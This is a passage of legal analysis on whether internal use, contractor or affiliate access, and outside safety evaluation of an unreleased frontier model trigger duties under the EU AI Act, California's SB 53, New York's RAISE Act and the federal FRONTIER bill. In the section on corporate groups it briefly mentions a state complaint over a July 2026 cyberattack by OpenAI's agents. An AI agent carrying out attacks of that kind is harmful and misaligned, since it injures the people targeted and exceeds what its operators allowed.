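He begins with systems, where the text supports his argument. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether insiders or outsiders operate it. A developer that gives its staff in the Union an in-house system supplies it for its own use there, which means it puts the system into service.

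Next, he argues that developers rarely use a frontier model on its own. To do valuable work, a model needs an interface, computing power and often permission to read or change other software. His example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. It made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. The Commission's separate guidelines on AI systems mention input and output interfaces among a system's components, so even a plain chat window for employees may make a model part of a system.

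Finally, because the developer has built its own model into its own system and put that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under the integration rule in recital 97, and the model duties apply. A model not built into a working system would remain outside the Act, but Pistillo expects few important internal uses to involve such a model.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate in-house systems that contain weaker, specialised models but not the ones most likely to cause systemic harm. The most capable models are often internal. He cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

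Even if internal use never places a model on the market, a developer that builds an in-house system on that model has still put the system into service, and the Act covers it as a system. Only the Act's duties for models are missing. Those are the important ones for a frontier model, so the objection to the narrower reading keeps some force, but it does not show that this reading leaves powerful internal systems unregulated.

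Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company's own business use is a "commercial activity" on the market. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation-related products defines the term to include use in a trader's own business. He doubts this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and almost erases the difference from putting into service. The comparison with the deforestation rules is also weak because those rules explicitly include own business use in the definition, while the AI Act does not.

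The integration rule is open to a milder form of the same objection. If the rule treats the model in nearly every useful internal system as placed on the market, the careful distinction in Article 2(1)(a) has little effect on internal use. Pistillo speculates that legislators may have seen no need to mention putting models into service. That is plausible, but it relies on a recital for a rule that they could easily have put in an article.

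Some of the model duties also make little sense for a model that nobody outside can use. A provider must document its model for companies that want to build on it and publish a summary of the training content. If internal use triggered both duties, M's developer would have to write documentation for companies that cannot use M and reveal an unreleased model to the public. But the duties to evaluate M and protect its weights make as much sense before release as after it. A court might use the recital's phrase "relevant obligations" to apply only the safety duties, although the articles do not provide for such a split.

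### Research and testing before release

Developers' best reply to Pistillo is Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. While M meets those conditions, it is not legally a general-purpose AI model. The integration rule concerns providers of general-purpose AI models, so it would not apply.

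Whether the exclusion applies depends on what the staff do with M. It plainly covers engineers who compare prototypes of M. The argument for applying it is much weaker when lawyers use M to draft contracts or recruiters use it to rank candidates. The recital limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research and development, but the word "sole" does not appear in the article. A developer could argue that the recital cannot add a condition. However, a court would probably read the article in light of the recital, because otherwise even brief prototyping would exempt a model that the company also used to run its payroll.

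Article 2(8) excludes activities, whereas Article 3(63) excludes models. Under Article 2(8), as quoted from the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on a model but not work done with it. On that reading, the exclusion covers safety staff who test a model for dangerous abilities, but not an accountant who uses it to prepare a tax return.

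The Article 2(8) exclusion also ends when the developer places the model on the market or puts the system into service, so it cannot settle whether internal use counts as either event. If the integration rule applies, the exclusion stops protecting M on the day the Dublin office starts using it for work; if not, the protection lasts until release as far as the model duties are concerned.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to check that it complies with the Act. Engineers who try out M on the company's live payment system are outside a laboratory, but they may not be checking legal compliance, so it is uncertain whether their trial meets that definition.

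A separate exemption in Article 2(6), for models and systems built and used solely for scientific research, matters mainly for research agents.

These provisions narrow Pistillo's argument but do not defeat it. They protect building and testing M, and they give the developer a reasonable defence when only researchers use M. They help little once the company uses M for its ordinary business. The developer must then rely on the meaning of "market", and the recital and the Commission's guidelines both weigh against the developer if the work is essential or affects people's rights.

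### When an internal version belongs to a released model

There is no dispute if a company's internal version is legally the same model as one it has already released. The European Commission defines a single model broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training on bulk data. Everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model.

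In the European Commission's view, a restricted version on sale and a helpful-only version kept for researchers are the same model, which is already on the market, so the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers both. California's law, by contrast, lets a developer leave helpful-only versions out of its public report.

The same view could cover a model that a company never intends to sell. The Commission cites distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as one reason for defining models broadly. Under that broad definition, a company that sold only the small model might also have placed the large one on the market. The Commission does not give that example, and a developer could object that two sets of weights with very different abilities are two models.

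M comes from a new pre-training run, so the developer's earlier sales in the EU do not decide M's status. But the developer plans to release M, and the Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of pre-training. Pistillo distinguishes the duties a provider has before releasing a covered model from the question of whether internal use alone brings a model under the Act. M's developer needs to do the risk work early however that question is answered. The dispute over internal use matters most for a model that its developer never releases.

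The Commission has not explained how duties during development fit with Article 2(8), which appears to exclude development from the Act. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify how the rules apply before market placement, but that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation. One way to reconcile the duties with the exclusion is to treat early risk work as a condition of lawful release. The Commission could then penalise a provider that released a model without doing this work, but would have no case against a company that developed a model and abandoned it before release.

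### The territorial limit

The analysis so far assumes that staff in Dublin use M. The Act applies to foreign companies, but placing on the market refers to the Union market, and putting into service for own use must happen "in the Union". If only engineers in California use M, on servers in Oregon, the text offers little basis for applying the model duties before release.

Pistillo gives staff in an EU office as an example of use in the Union but does not otherwise settle what the phrase means. It could refer to the location of the users, the servers or the effects. The users' location is the most natural reading, because they are the people using the system. On that reading, one team in Dublin with access to M could be enough to count as use in the Union, even if thousands of colleagues in California had it first.

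Eight of the Commission's examples are tied to the Union or European market, though Orrick describes all of them that way. The exception is the internal-process example, which covers processes that affect the rights of people "in the Union" and processes essential to a product or service, with no territorial wording for the second group. Read literally, it would cover an American company that used a model in California to run a service for Americans alone. Article 3(9) rules that out because nothing has reached the Union market.

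The case is harder when an American team's work with M is essential to a service that Europeans buy. The service reaches the Union market, but M does not, at least in any ordinary sense. The Commission could argue that M's contribution to the service is enough to place M on the market. The developer could reply that a factory does not place its machine tools on the market by exporting the goods they make.

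The table applies three interpretations to M before its release. Under the own-use reading, a company's own use never places a model on the market.

| Use of M | Own-use reading | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff test M for dangerous abilities and do nothing else with it | No | Probably not | No, while M is not in service |
| Dublin staff summarise meetings with an assistant built on M | No | Unclear | Yes, unless the recital's exemption applies |
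| Dublin recruiters rank applicants with it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dublin engineers use it for work essential to the company's paid service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers in California do the same work, and nobody in the EU has access | No | Unclear | Probably not |

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping M from its European offices until release. Sending those offices M's output could still matter, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. Pistillo thinks this could include research that an in-house system produces abroad and European colleagues use. But that provision concerns systems, and recital 97 does not treat a model as placed on the market merely because its output reaches the Union.

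## Employees, contractors and companies in the same group

The American definitions of deployment and the European idea of a market both assume that a court can tell the developer from everyone else. That line can be unclear because the people who use a model for a company may be its employees, its contractors, or staff of a subsidiary with its own board and finances. SB 53 does not include "third party" among its twelve defined terms, which Counsel Stack, a legal research site, lists in full.

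### Employees

The law generally treats what employees do in the course of their jobs as the company's own conduct, so when an engineer runs M for work, the developer is using its own model. If employees counted as third parties, the developer would deploy M as soon as one of its accountants used it to check invoices, and would have to publish a transparency report by then. The separate duty to assess risks from "internal use" would then apply mostly to models it had already deployed.

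The rules on safety frameworks in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* support the same conclusion. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so the drafters assumed that some people with access are insiders, without saying who they are. The FRONTIER bill has a similar rule on weights but omits that phrase.

The argument is weaker when employees use M for themselves. Suppose the developer lets staff use M at home for anything they like, and an engineer plans a holiday with it. She is not acting for the company, and the company gave her access for private uses like this. The state could argue that she is a third party while she uses M privately. The developer would reply that nobody calls a company's own employee a third party, even off duty. It could also describe home use as evaluation, since software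 companies often ask staff to try a product in daily life and report its faults. That defence is plausible if the company collects the reports and acts on them, but not if the account is simply a perk.

An engineer who secretly uses M for a side business is less of a problem, because the developer never made the model available for that purpose. If the company gives her husband an account, he is a third party on any reading.

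Secondment, in which one employer lends a worker to another, is harder to classify. Suppose the developer lends an engineer to a customer for six months. She stays on the developer's payroll and keeps her access to M, but the customer sets her tasks, and she now uses M to write the customer's code. Although only an employee of the developer formally has access, the customer has more control over how M is used than a client has when the developer's staff run M on the client's data and send back results.

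Courts face a similar problem when a borrowed worker is injured and they must decide who employed her. In *Kowalski v. Shell Oil* (1979), California's Supreme Court treated control over the details of the work as the main consideration. That case concerned workers' compensation, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that the state's argument grows stronger as the customer controls more of the details of the engineer's work.

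The same reasoning helps the developer when it borrows staff instead of lending them. An engineer from a chip supplier who joins the developer's team and takes instructions only from its managers looks much like an employee. But if she also uses M on the supplier's chip designs, the supplier benefits from the model, and the developer needs another defence.

### The computer maker's staff

European product law treats a workforce as part of the employer in determining when a product is put into service. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) explains that a product an employer puts into service for its employees is put into service when they first use it. This fits the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service, which covers supply for the provider's own use and does not require the employees to be a separate party.

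An example in section 2.12 of the guide suggests otherwise. A manufacturer of personal computers in the EU supplies some of the computers it makes to its employees on 1 February 2019. The European Commission concludes that the manufacturer placed those computers on the market that day, because it supplied them for use on the Union market. The Commission cites section 2.3 for this, which also explains that a product made for one's own use is normally not placed on the market.

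The law firm Cooley noticed the apparent conflict when the guide came out. If a company's use of its own computers includes use by its staff, the general rule and the example lead to opposite results in the same situation. The general rule was long-standing and the example was new in 2022, and the Commission kept both without explaining how they fit together.

There are at least two ways to reconcile them. The computers may have been a gift or benefit for employees to keep, in which case the company transferred property to other people and the ordinary rule applies. The example does not mention whether the staff use them for work. Alternatively, the important words may be "its own PC production". The exception covers products manufactured for own use, but these computers seem to come from stock made for sale. A company that takes goods from that stock has not manufactured them for itself,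 even if it keeps them.

Under the second reading, letting the Dublin staff use M before its release to customers could place it on the Union market, because its developer always intended to sell it. The same use would not place a model trained solely for in-house use on the market. But the comparison with goods is weak. The guide applies to goods whose manufacture is complete and excludes transfers of pre-production units for testing, whereas staff often use versions of a model that is still in training. The guide also applies to each product separately, so a computer on an employee's desk has no effect on the thousands still in the warehouse. A model has no such units, so if one employee's account placed M on the market, the provider's duties would apply to the whole model.

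The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also weaken the comparison. They treat internal use as market placement only when it meets certain conditions, which would be unnecessary if supplying a model to employees always counted as market placement. The computer example does help the Commission in one respect, because it shows that the Blue Guide does not always treat staff and employer as a single person. Cooley notes that authorities rely heavily on the guide although it is not binding.

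### Contractors

Companies use "contractor" for different arrangements. A freelance engineer may use the developer's laptop, work in the developer's code and have her work reviewed each day by a manager. An outsourcing firm may receive fifty accounts and decide which of its staff will use them. Both have contracts with the developer, so having a contract does not determine whether they are third parties.

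The best argument for treating the freelancer's use as internal is that she works as part of the developer. She uses M on the developer's systems, at its direction and only for its business. If she counted as a third party, moving her from the payroll to an hourly contract would turn internal use into deployment, even though M, the task and the risk stayed the same.

The state could answer that the legislature exempts contractors explicitly when it wants to. California's consumer privacy law excludes a business's service providers and contractors from its definition of "third party," and SB 53 has no similar exclusion. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, expressly counted some contractors as employees in its whistleblower provisions. These comparisons show that the legislature could have written a clearer rule. They are less persuasive for a lone freelancer, because the privacy law's exemption mainly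 covers separate businesses that handle data for others.

Employment law may also support the freelancer's side of the argument. For wage and similar purposes, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves three things, including that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer would struggle to prove that about someone who writes its AI software, though some professional and business-to-business contracts are exempt. The presumption does not apply to SB 53, but a developer that must treat a worker as an employee for wage purposes can reasonably object if the state calls her an outsider under that law.

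There is a much stronger case for calling the outsourcing firm a third party, because its managers choose the users, it has its own business, and it could use the model for other clients. Whether the developer has deployed M then depends on the development-or-evaluation exclusion. The table gives the most likely answers under the Californian definition, which New York and the FRONTIER bill share in substance.

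| Contractor's work with M | Third party? | Mainly to develop or evaluate M? | Deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer writes product code on the developer's systems, under its managers | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A labelling firm's staff score M's answers for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
| A law firm tests whether M reproduces copyrighted books | Yes | Yes | No |
| A law firm uses M to draft the developer's leases | Yes | No | Probably |
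| A payroll firm uses M to calculate the developer's salaries | Yes | No | Probably |
| A design studio uses M to build the app in which the developer will sell it | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |

The two law-firm cases show that the exclusion depends on the task rather than the profession. The design studio is less clear-cut, because an app for M is part of the same commercial project. But the exclusion covers developing "the frontier model", and code for buttons and menus does not change the model.

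Many developers will find the payroll case absurd. The firm works for the developer, sees only the developer's data and sells nobody access to M, yet the developer could have to tell the public about an unreleased model because one clerk has an account. The developer can argue that the firm is its agent and that M still serves only the developer's own business. This argument is stronger if the clerk has to work inside the developer's systems and cannot use M for other clients.

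However, the legislature's only exception for third-party access covers development and evaluation, and a court would be reluctant to add another for outsourced services. The state could also point out that the problem is easy to avoid, since the payroll firm can use an already public model. A developer that wants to keep M secret should be especially careful with general-purpose accounts, because a labelling firm's staff can start using them for office work without the developer noticing.

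In the EU, an outsourcing firm is plainly a separate legal person from the developer, so giving it access to M for use in the Union meets the condition of supply to another person, which employee use may not meet. It is less certain that this supply is "in the course of a commercial activity", because the developer is buying a service rather than selling one. The Commission would have a reasonable case that it is, since the Act covers free supply and the firm needs M to earn its fee.

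Giving contractors access to a model is less likely to count as placing it on the market if they use it for development work. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer may send a product to subcontractors for processing as long as the manufacturer keeps overall control, and a product cannot be placed on the market until its manufacture is complete. This protects a labelling firm in Spain that scores M's answers, because it is helping to make M, but there is no similar protection for a Spanish payroll firm.

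The Act's definition of "deployer" applies to AI systems and depends on who has authority over the use, so it can help classify contractors. The freelancer uses M under the developer's authority, so the developer is the deployer. An outsourcing firm that decides how to use M is probably a deployer itself.

### Companies in the same group

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The term matters for the size threshold, but the definition of "deploy" in Counsel Stack's list does not mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether a sister company is part of the developer or a third party.

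The wording favours treating a subsidiary as a third party. A frontier developer is "a person" that trained a model, and a subsidiary is legally another person. The drafters wrote "together with its affiliates" where they wanted to count the group as a whole, but they did not exclude affiliates from "third party" in the definition of "deploy". Congress did exclude them in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which restricts what banks may share with a "nonaffiliated third party". The word "nonaffiliated" would be redundant if affiliates could never be third parties.

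The US Supreme Court has also treated companies in a group as separate unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), it refused to treat a government that owned a parent company as the owner of the parent's subsidiaries. If sharing a model within a group counted as internal use, a conglomerate could give an unreleased model to 100,000 people in a dozen businesses and publish nothing about it.

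The developer can argue that few people would call a wholly owned subsidiary an outsider. SB 53 already measures size across the whole group, so it would be inconsistent to treat the companies as separate for deployment. The developer can also cite *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under the main antitrust statute, because they are in substance one enterprise.

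This argument is much stronger for developers with foreign offices, because a multinational usually employs its staff abroad through local subsidiaries. If every affiliate were a third party, the developer would deploy M as soon as engineers at its Irish subsidiary started using it on a project run from San Francisco. Their Californian colleagues' use of M on the same project would be internal, and the only difference would be which group company employed them.

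A court could avoid that result by treating staff abroad like the directed freelancer, as people who work for the developer regardless of which company pays them. A subsidiary that uses M in a separate business would still be a third party. This distinction is the most sensible one, although it does not appear in the statute. M's third stage, use by such a subsidiary, is therefore probably deployment, but the question is close.

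Such a case could arise at Alphabet, whose companies include Google DeepMind, which builds AI models, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Pistillo cites both companies' use of AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, as an example of internal use. AlphaFold is too specialised to be a frontier model, so no deployment test applies to it.

Suppose Google DeepMind gave Isomorphic Labs an unreleased Gemini model above the threshold. On Pistillo's usage, the model would still be internal. Under SB 53, the state could argue that Isomorphic is a separate person with its own business. The exclusion for developing or evaluating the model would not apply, because Isomorphic would be using Gemini to design drugs.

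The structure of a corporate group can also make it hard to identify the developer. One company may employ the researchers, another may own the chips, and a third may hold the rights to the model. SB 53 covers a person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which could describe more than one of these companies. If two companies trained a model together, neither is obviously a third party to the other.

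The state has not yet had to take a position on this question. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as separate defendants and then calls them jointly "OpenAI", as lawyers routinely do. The caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, neither of which depends on SB 53's definition of deployment.

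#### The federal bill's missing word

The July text of the FRONTIER bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition does not cover direct control, which California's does.

Suppose a developer earned $40 million over the past 36 months and spent $2 billion on AI development, and its direct parent earned $90 billion. Under the bill's literal wording, the parent is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. The developer stays below the $50 million threshold and is not a large frontier developer. If the parent puts a holding company between them, the parent becomes an affiliate and its revenue counts. This distinction seems to serve no purpose, and a court might correct it as a drafting error. Courts make such corrections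 cautiously, but Congress could fix the problem by adding "directly or" to the revised text.

The bill also requires a large developer to hire a "third party" for a yearly audit, and it bars the developer from hiring one if either has a financial interest in the other. This suggests that a company partly owned by the developer can still be a third party, since otherwise part of the ban would be unnecessary. But the ban also covers small shareholdings that give no control, so it would have a purpose even if affiliates were never third parties.

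#### Groups in European product law

The Blue Guide's rule refers to two "legal or natural persons", and a subsidiary is a legal person. The treatment of M's Dublin office could therefore depend on which company employs the staff, even if their work is identical. If they work for the American company itself, through a branch, the developer can argue that it has supplied M to nobody. If they work for an Irish subsidiary, one legal person has given another access to M, and the defence of own use is weaker.

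The developer could answer that a transfer within a group does not reach any market. EU competition law gives this argument some support. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), the Court of Justice held that the ban on cartels does not cover agreements between a parent and subsidiaries that have no real independence from it. But competition law applies to economic units, while the Blue Guide refers to persons.

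The guide's other example about a group also favours the Commission. A toy manufacturer sends a toy to its own distribution branch, and the European Commission treats this as placing the toy on the market "even if the distributor belongs to the manufacturer". The developer can fairly say that this is a different activity, because the toy is on its way to customers, while a subsidiary that keeps M for its own staff is the last user. That argument is open to challenge because the Act's definition covers supply for "distribution or use".

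### What companies mean by "internal"

Developers and researchers defined internal use before any court had considered the statutory definitions, and their definitions differ. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* limits internal use to models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". It has a separate category for giving a final version to a limited set of vetted external parties. An outside expert is therefore external, but a contractor might count as "personnel", which the framework does not define.

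The test in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is whether access or use is "exclusively for the developing organization". "For" is broader than "by", and could include a payroll firm that uses the model only on the developer's behalf. "Organization" could include a whole corporate group. The paper draws on a definition in the International AI Safety Report that contrasts use by the developer with release to the public or to private customers, but many contractors fit neither description.

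Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy give the broadest definition on outside access. Pistillo quotes their description of internal models as accessible only to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts". This sensibly describes industry practice, since a model that three outside testers can use is hardly public, but the statutory test depends on what those experts are doing. The exclusion applies if they are testing the model, whereas even three experts using it for their own research are enough for deployment.

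A company cannot change the meaning of "deploy" by defining "internal" broadly. If M's developer called its forty preview customers part of an "extended internal team", it would still have to publish a transparency report when it gave them access for their own work. Meta acknowledges that neither industry nor regulators agree on some of these terms and reserves the right to update its definitions.

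A company's own definition can, however, create obligations that the statute alone would not. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law does not prescribe most of the safeguards, but a developer that fails to follow the ones it promised in its framework commits a violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists this failure among the grounds for penalties.

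Suppose the framework for M defines internal use as use by employees only, and commits the developer to a full set of cyber tests before anyone else gets access. If a manager opens an account for the directed freelancer before the tests are finished, the developer has broken its framework, even though a court might well decide that the freelancer is not a third party and that the developer has therefore not deployed M. If the framework had instead defined internal use to include contractors and affiliates, the freelancer's account would have complied with it. Giving a subsidiary access would also have complied, but the developer could still have owed a transparency report under the statute.

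A developer that uses a vague term may be making a misleading statement about its compliance, for example if it announces that M is available only to "personnel" when an outsourcing firm has fifty accounts. SB 53 protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could use this protection to defend a broad reading of "personnel". But according to Public.Law's copy, the protection applies only to the rules on false and misleading statements. A developer that broke its framework by honest mistake would need a different defence.

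Developers can revise their definitions. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Moving contractors from "external" to "internal" would probably be material if it let them use a model without tests that would otherwise have had to come first. The developer wouldn't need the state's approval, so the main restraint is having to explain the change publicly.

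The FRONTIER bill would leave developers less freedom. It would direct a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements could include a common definition of internal use, although the July text does not require one. An outside auditor would check compliance with the framework each year, and would therefore have to interpret the developer's definition and ask for a list of account holders.

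## Outside evaluators and government safety institutes

At the fourth stage of model M's release, a government safety institute tests it for dangerous abilities before any customer has access. Private evaluators such as METR do similar work. Both are outside the developer, so giving them access would normally count as deployment under the American definitions unless the development-or-evaluation exclusion applies. European law has no such exclusion, so the developer must show that a model sent out for testing has not reached the market.

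### What evaluators receive

In the simplest arrangement, evaluators send requests to the model through an interface and read its answers, as a customer would. This shows how the product behaves, but filters and trained refusals can hide what the model can do. To measure its underlying abilities, evaluators need a version with fewer safeguards, such as a helpful-only one. Some tests also require the model's written reasoning or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request.

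The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists all of these among the things an evaluation team may need. For tests after release, it names four ways to provide access: through an API, on the developer's premises, on hardware the developer supplies, or by publishing the weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,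 including some of unreleased advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them.

The form of access does not affect whether the American exclusion applies. An evaluator may modify M by fine-tuning it or copy M by loading the weights onto a classified network, and neither is deployment if the main purpose is to evaluate M. A developer can therefore hand over a complete copy of M for evaluation without deploying it, but providing even one interface account for other work is deployment.

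Neither state requires developers to let outsiders run their models. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently just say so in its transparency report.

### Government bodies as third parties

A developer could argue that a public institute is not a third party. New York's definition of "person" is a list ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to leave out government bodies. If only a person can be a third party, giving CAISI access is not deployment in New York, whatever CAISI does with the model. But the definition of "deploy" does not use the word "person", and courts presume that different words have different meanings, so a cautious developer would rely on the exclusion instead.

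New York also exempts its accredited universities from the law when they do academic research on AI models. This exemption covers a university that trains its own frontier model, but it probably does not help a company that gives a university access to M, because the company is the one that must publish a transparency report.

The status of government bodies matters most when officials do more than test. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's work. An analyst who checks whether M can find flaws in software is evaluating it. If she then keeps her account mainly to write her agency's reports, the exclusion no longer covers her access.

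If a deployment is confidential for reasons of security or national security, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the developer send its transparency report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and delay publication until the first deployment without such confidentiality terms. New York lets developers redact a report to protect national security, but even a redacted report reveals that the model exists.

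### "Primary purpose" in practice

The purpose of access is different from the developer's motive for granting it. Suppose M's developer invites a respected laboratory to test M in the hope of a favourable quotation for the launch. The developer's motive is marketing, but the purpose of the laboratory's access is still to evaluate M. If motives counted, few tests would qualify, since companies often commission them to reassure customers or regulators.

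The developer and the evaluator may also have different aims. NIST wants its agreements to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. A developer may care more about finding faults before release. Both aims require measuring what the model can do, so the exclusion applies whichever side's purpose a court examines.

The same agreements also cover "other research", which is less certain to qualify. A project that uses M as a convenient tool for studying how to secure AI systems in general does not evaluate M. If the project is a small part of a testing programme, evaluation is probably still the primary purpose of the access. If a separate team gets its own account for the project, a court might consider that account separately.

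Publishing results seldom changes whether a project counts as evaluating a model or using it. A paper on how well M answers questions about pathogens comes from an evaluation. But a laboratory that has M sort 10,000 interview transcripts for a paper on the labour market is using the model, even if it also learns something about M's accuracy. One workable test, though no statute contains it, is whether the project would make equal sense with another model. The labour-market paper would, but a study of M's knowledge of pathogens would not, because M is its subject.

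The contract is better evidence of the primary purpose than the number of requests, especially if it lists the planned tests, sets an end date and bans other work. Counting requests works poorly because an evaluator might have M write thousands of lines of software for running the tests, and that work serves the evaluation.

A developer may not be able to see an outside evaluator's requests, because companies that have signed the code of practice are not allowed to store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. This protects the tests, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model to answer them. It also means a developer can honestly fail to notice that an evaluator has moved on to other work.

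If an evaluator keeps its account for its own research, the access becomes deployment, and the transparency report is due then rather than at public release. This matters little if M is released the next day. But if the release slips by three weeks, the report is three weeks late, which would be expensive under the FRONTIER bill's daily penalties. Developers can avoid this by having evaluators' accounts expire when the tests end.

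#### Evaluating a different model

The exclusion, which refers to "the frontier model", covers a laboratory that ranks M against four rivals, because M is one of the models it is testing. On the natural reading, the exclusion does not cover a laboratory that uses M to grade a rival's answers.

New York's legislative history supports that reading. The New York State Senate's copy of the original RAISE Act contains an exception for "other frontier models", which the amended act dropped. The developer could plausibly reply that legislators were copying California's definition and had no particular view about graders, but a court would still need some basis in the current wording for a wider exclusion.

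The result is awkward for safety research. An evaluator may want to use the strongest available model to look for faults in another, because people cannot read every test's output. If that model is M, its developer would have to publish a report on M to help test someone else's product. The developer could instead offer a model that is already public, but the search would be weaker.

The exclusion should also cover the case where an institute tests a helpful-only version of M to judge the risks of the version customers will get. Read literally, it might not, because the institute has received one model in order to evaluate another. But the two versions share most of their training, and the institute is also evaluating the one it has. Developers frequently give CAISI helpful-only versions, so treating this as deployment would defeat the exclusion in one of its most common uses.

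### Testing and the Union market

The Blue Guide's list of transfers that do not place a product on the market includes those "for testing or validating pre-production units considered still in the stage of manufacture". This exception applies only if the recipient is testing or validating a product whose manufacture is unfinished.

A model still in training fits this rule fairly well. Its weights are changing, and the developer may alter it in response to the results, as a car maker does with a prototype. It is harder to decide when manufacture ends, because developers continue to fine-tune models after release. If a model counted as unfinished for as long as its developer planned to change it, no model would count as being on the market. It is more sensible to treat manufacture as finished once the developer has decided which version to release.

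The pre-production rule does not cover that finished version when the developer sends it to an evaluator, but other parts of the guide support the argument that this transfer is not market placement. In the guide, supplying a product for "use" means supplying it for the purpose that the manufacturer intended. A laboratory that checks whether M would help someone build a weapon is not using M for its intended purpose. Under the guide, a foreign manufacturer also does not place a product on the market when it transfers the product to a representative in the Union whom it has engaged to ensure compliance. An evaluator has a different legal role, but this exclusion shows that handing over a finished product is not always market placement.

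The required order of events also suggests that sending M to an outside evaluator does not place it on the market. Under EU product law, a manufacturer must complete its conformity assessment, including any part that an outside body performs, before it places the product on the market. The code of practice also puts external evaluation of models before that date. If sending M to an evaluator placed it on the market, a developer could never complete an external evaluation in time. The American laws would create the same problem without their exclusion, because the transparency report is due by deployment and must describe the evaluators' involvement.

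These arguments do not protect a laboratory in Paris that keeps M for its own research after the tests. The developer could point to the AI Act's exclusions for research done before a model is placed on the market, including Article 2(8), but the Commission could answer that supplying M to the laboratory placed it on the market. Tests by British or American institutes in their own countries do not raise this question, because giving them the model does not supply it to the Union market.

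The table applies both sets of rules to M before its release. The European answers assume an evaluator in the Union.

| Access to M | Deployment under the American third-party test? | Placed on the Union market? |
|---|---|---|
| An institute tests M for dangerous abilities and publishes the results | No | Probably not |
| A laboratory ranks M against four rivals | No | Probably not |
| A laboratory uses M to grade a rival's answers | Probably | Unclear |
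| A laboratory keeps M after its tests for unrelated research | Yes | Unclear |
| A company with a testing contract uses M mainly to design drugs | Yes | Probably |
| An auditor reads records about M but does not run it | No | No |

### External evaluation under the code of practice

The code's safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, as the European Commission explains, a category that includes M. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing such a model on the market. Qualified, independent outside evaluators have to take part, with two exceptions:

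- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met the code's conditions. Among other things, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

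The first exception is unlikely to help a developer whose new model is more capable than its old ones. The second closely resembles a proposal from the think tank interface, which wanted outside assessment unless a four-week search found nobody qualified.

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A provider that first holds a 20-day public call for evaluators, also counted in business days, therefore needs about eight weeks before release, plus time to negotiate a contract and fix any problems the evaluators find. In its report to the AI Office, the provider must include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used no outside evaluators.

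The duty continues after release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. Providers normally cannot block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

The code requires much less while a model is in internal use. Signatories must run lighter evaluations throughout development, but these can be automated and need not involve outsiders. Under the own-use reading of the AI Act, the company could use M internally for a year before the code required any external test. Under the Commission's reading, M would reach the market when the company first used it for work essential to a paid service in the Union, so the outside evaluation would have to happen before then.

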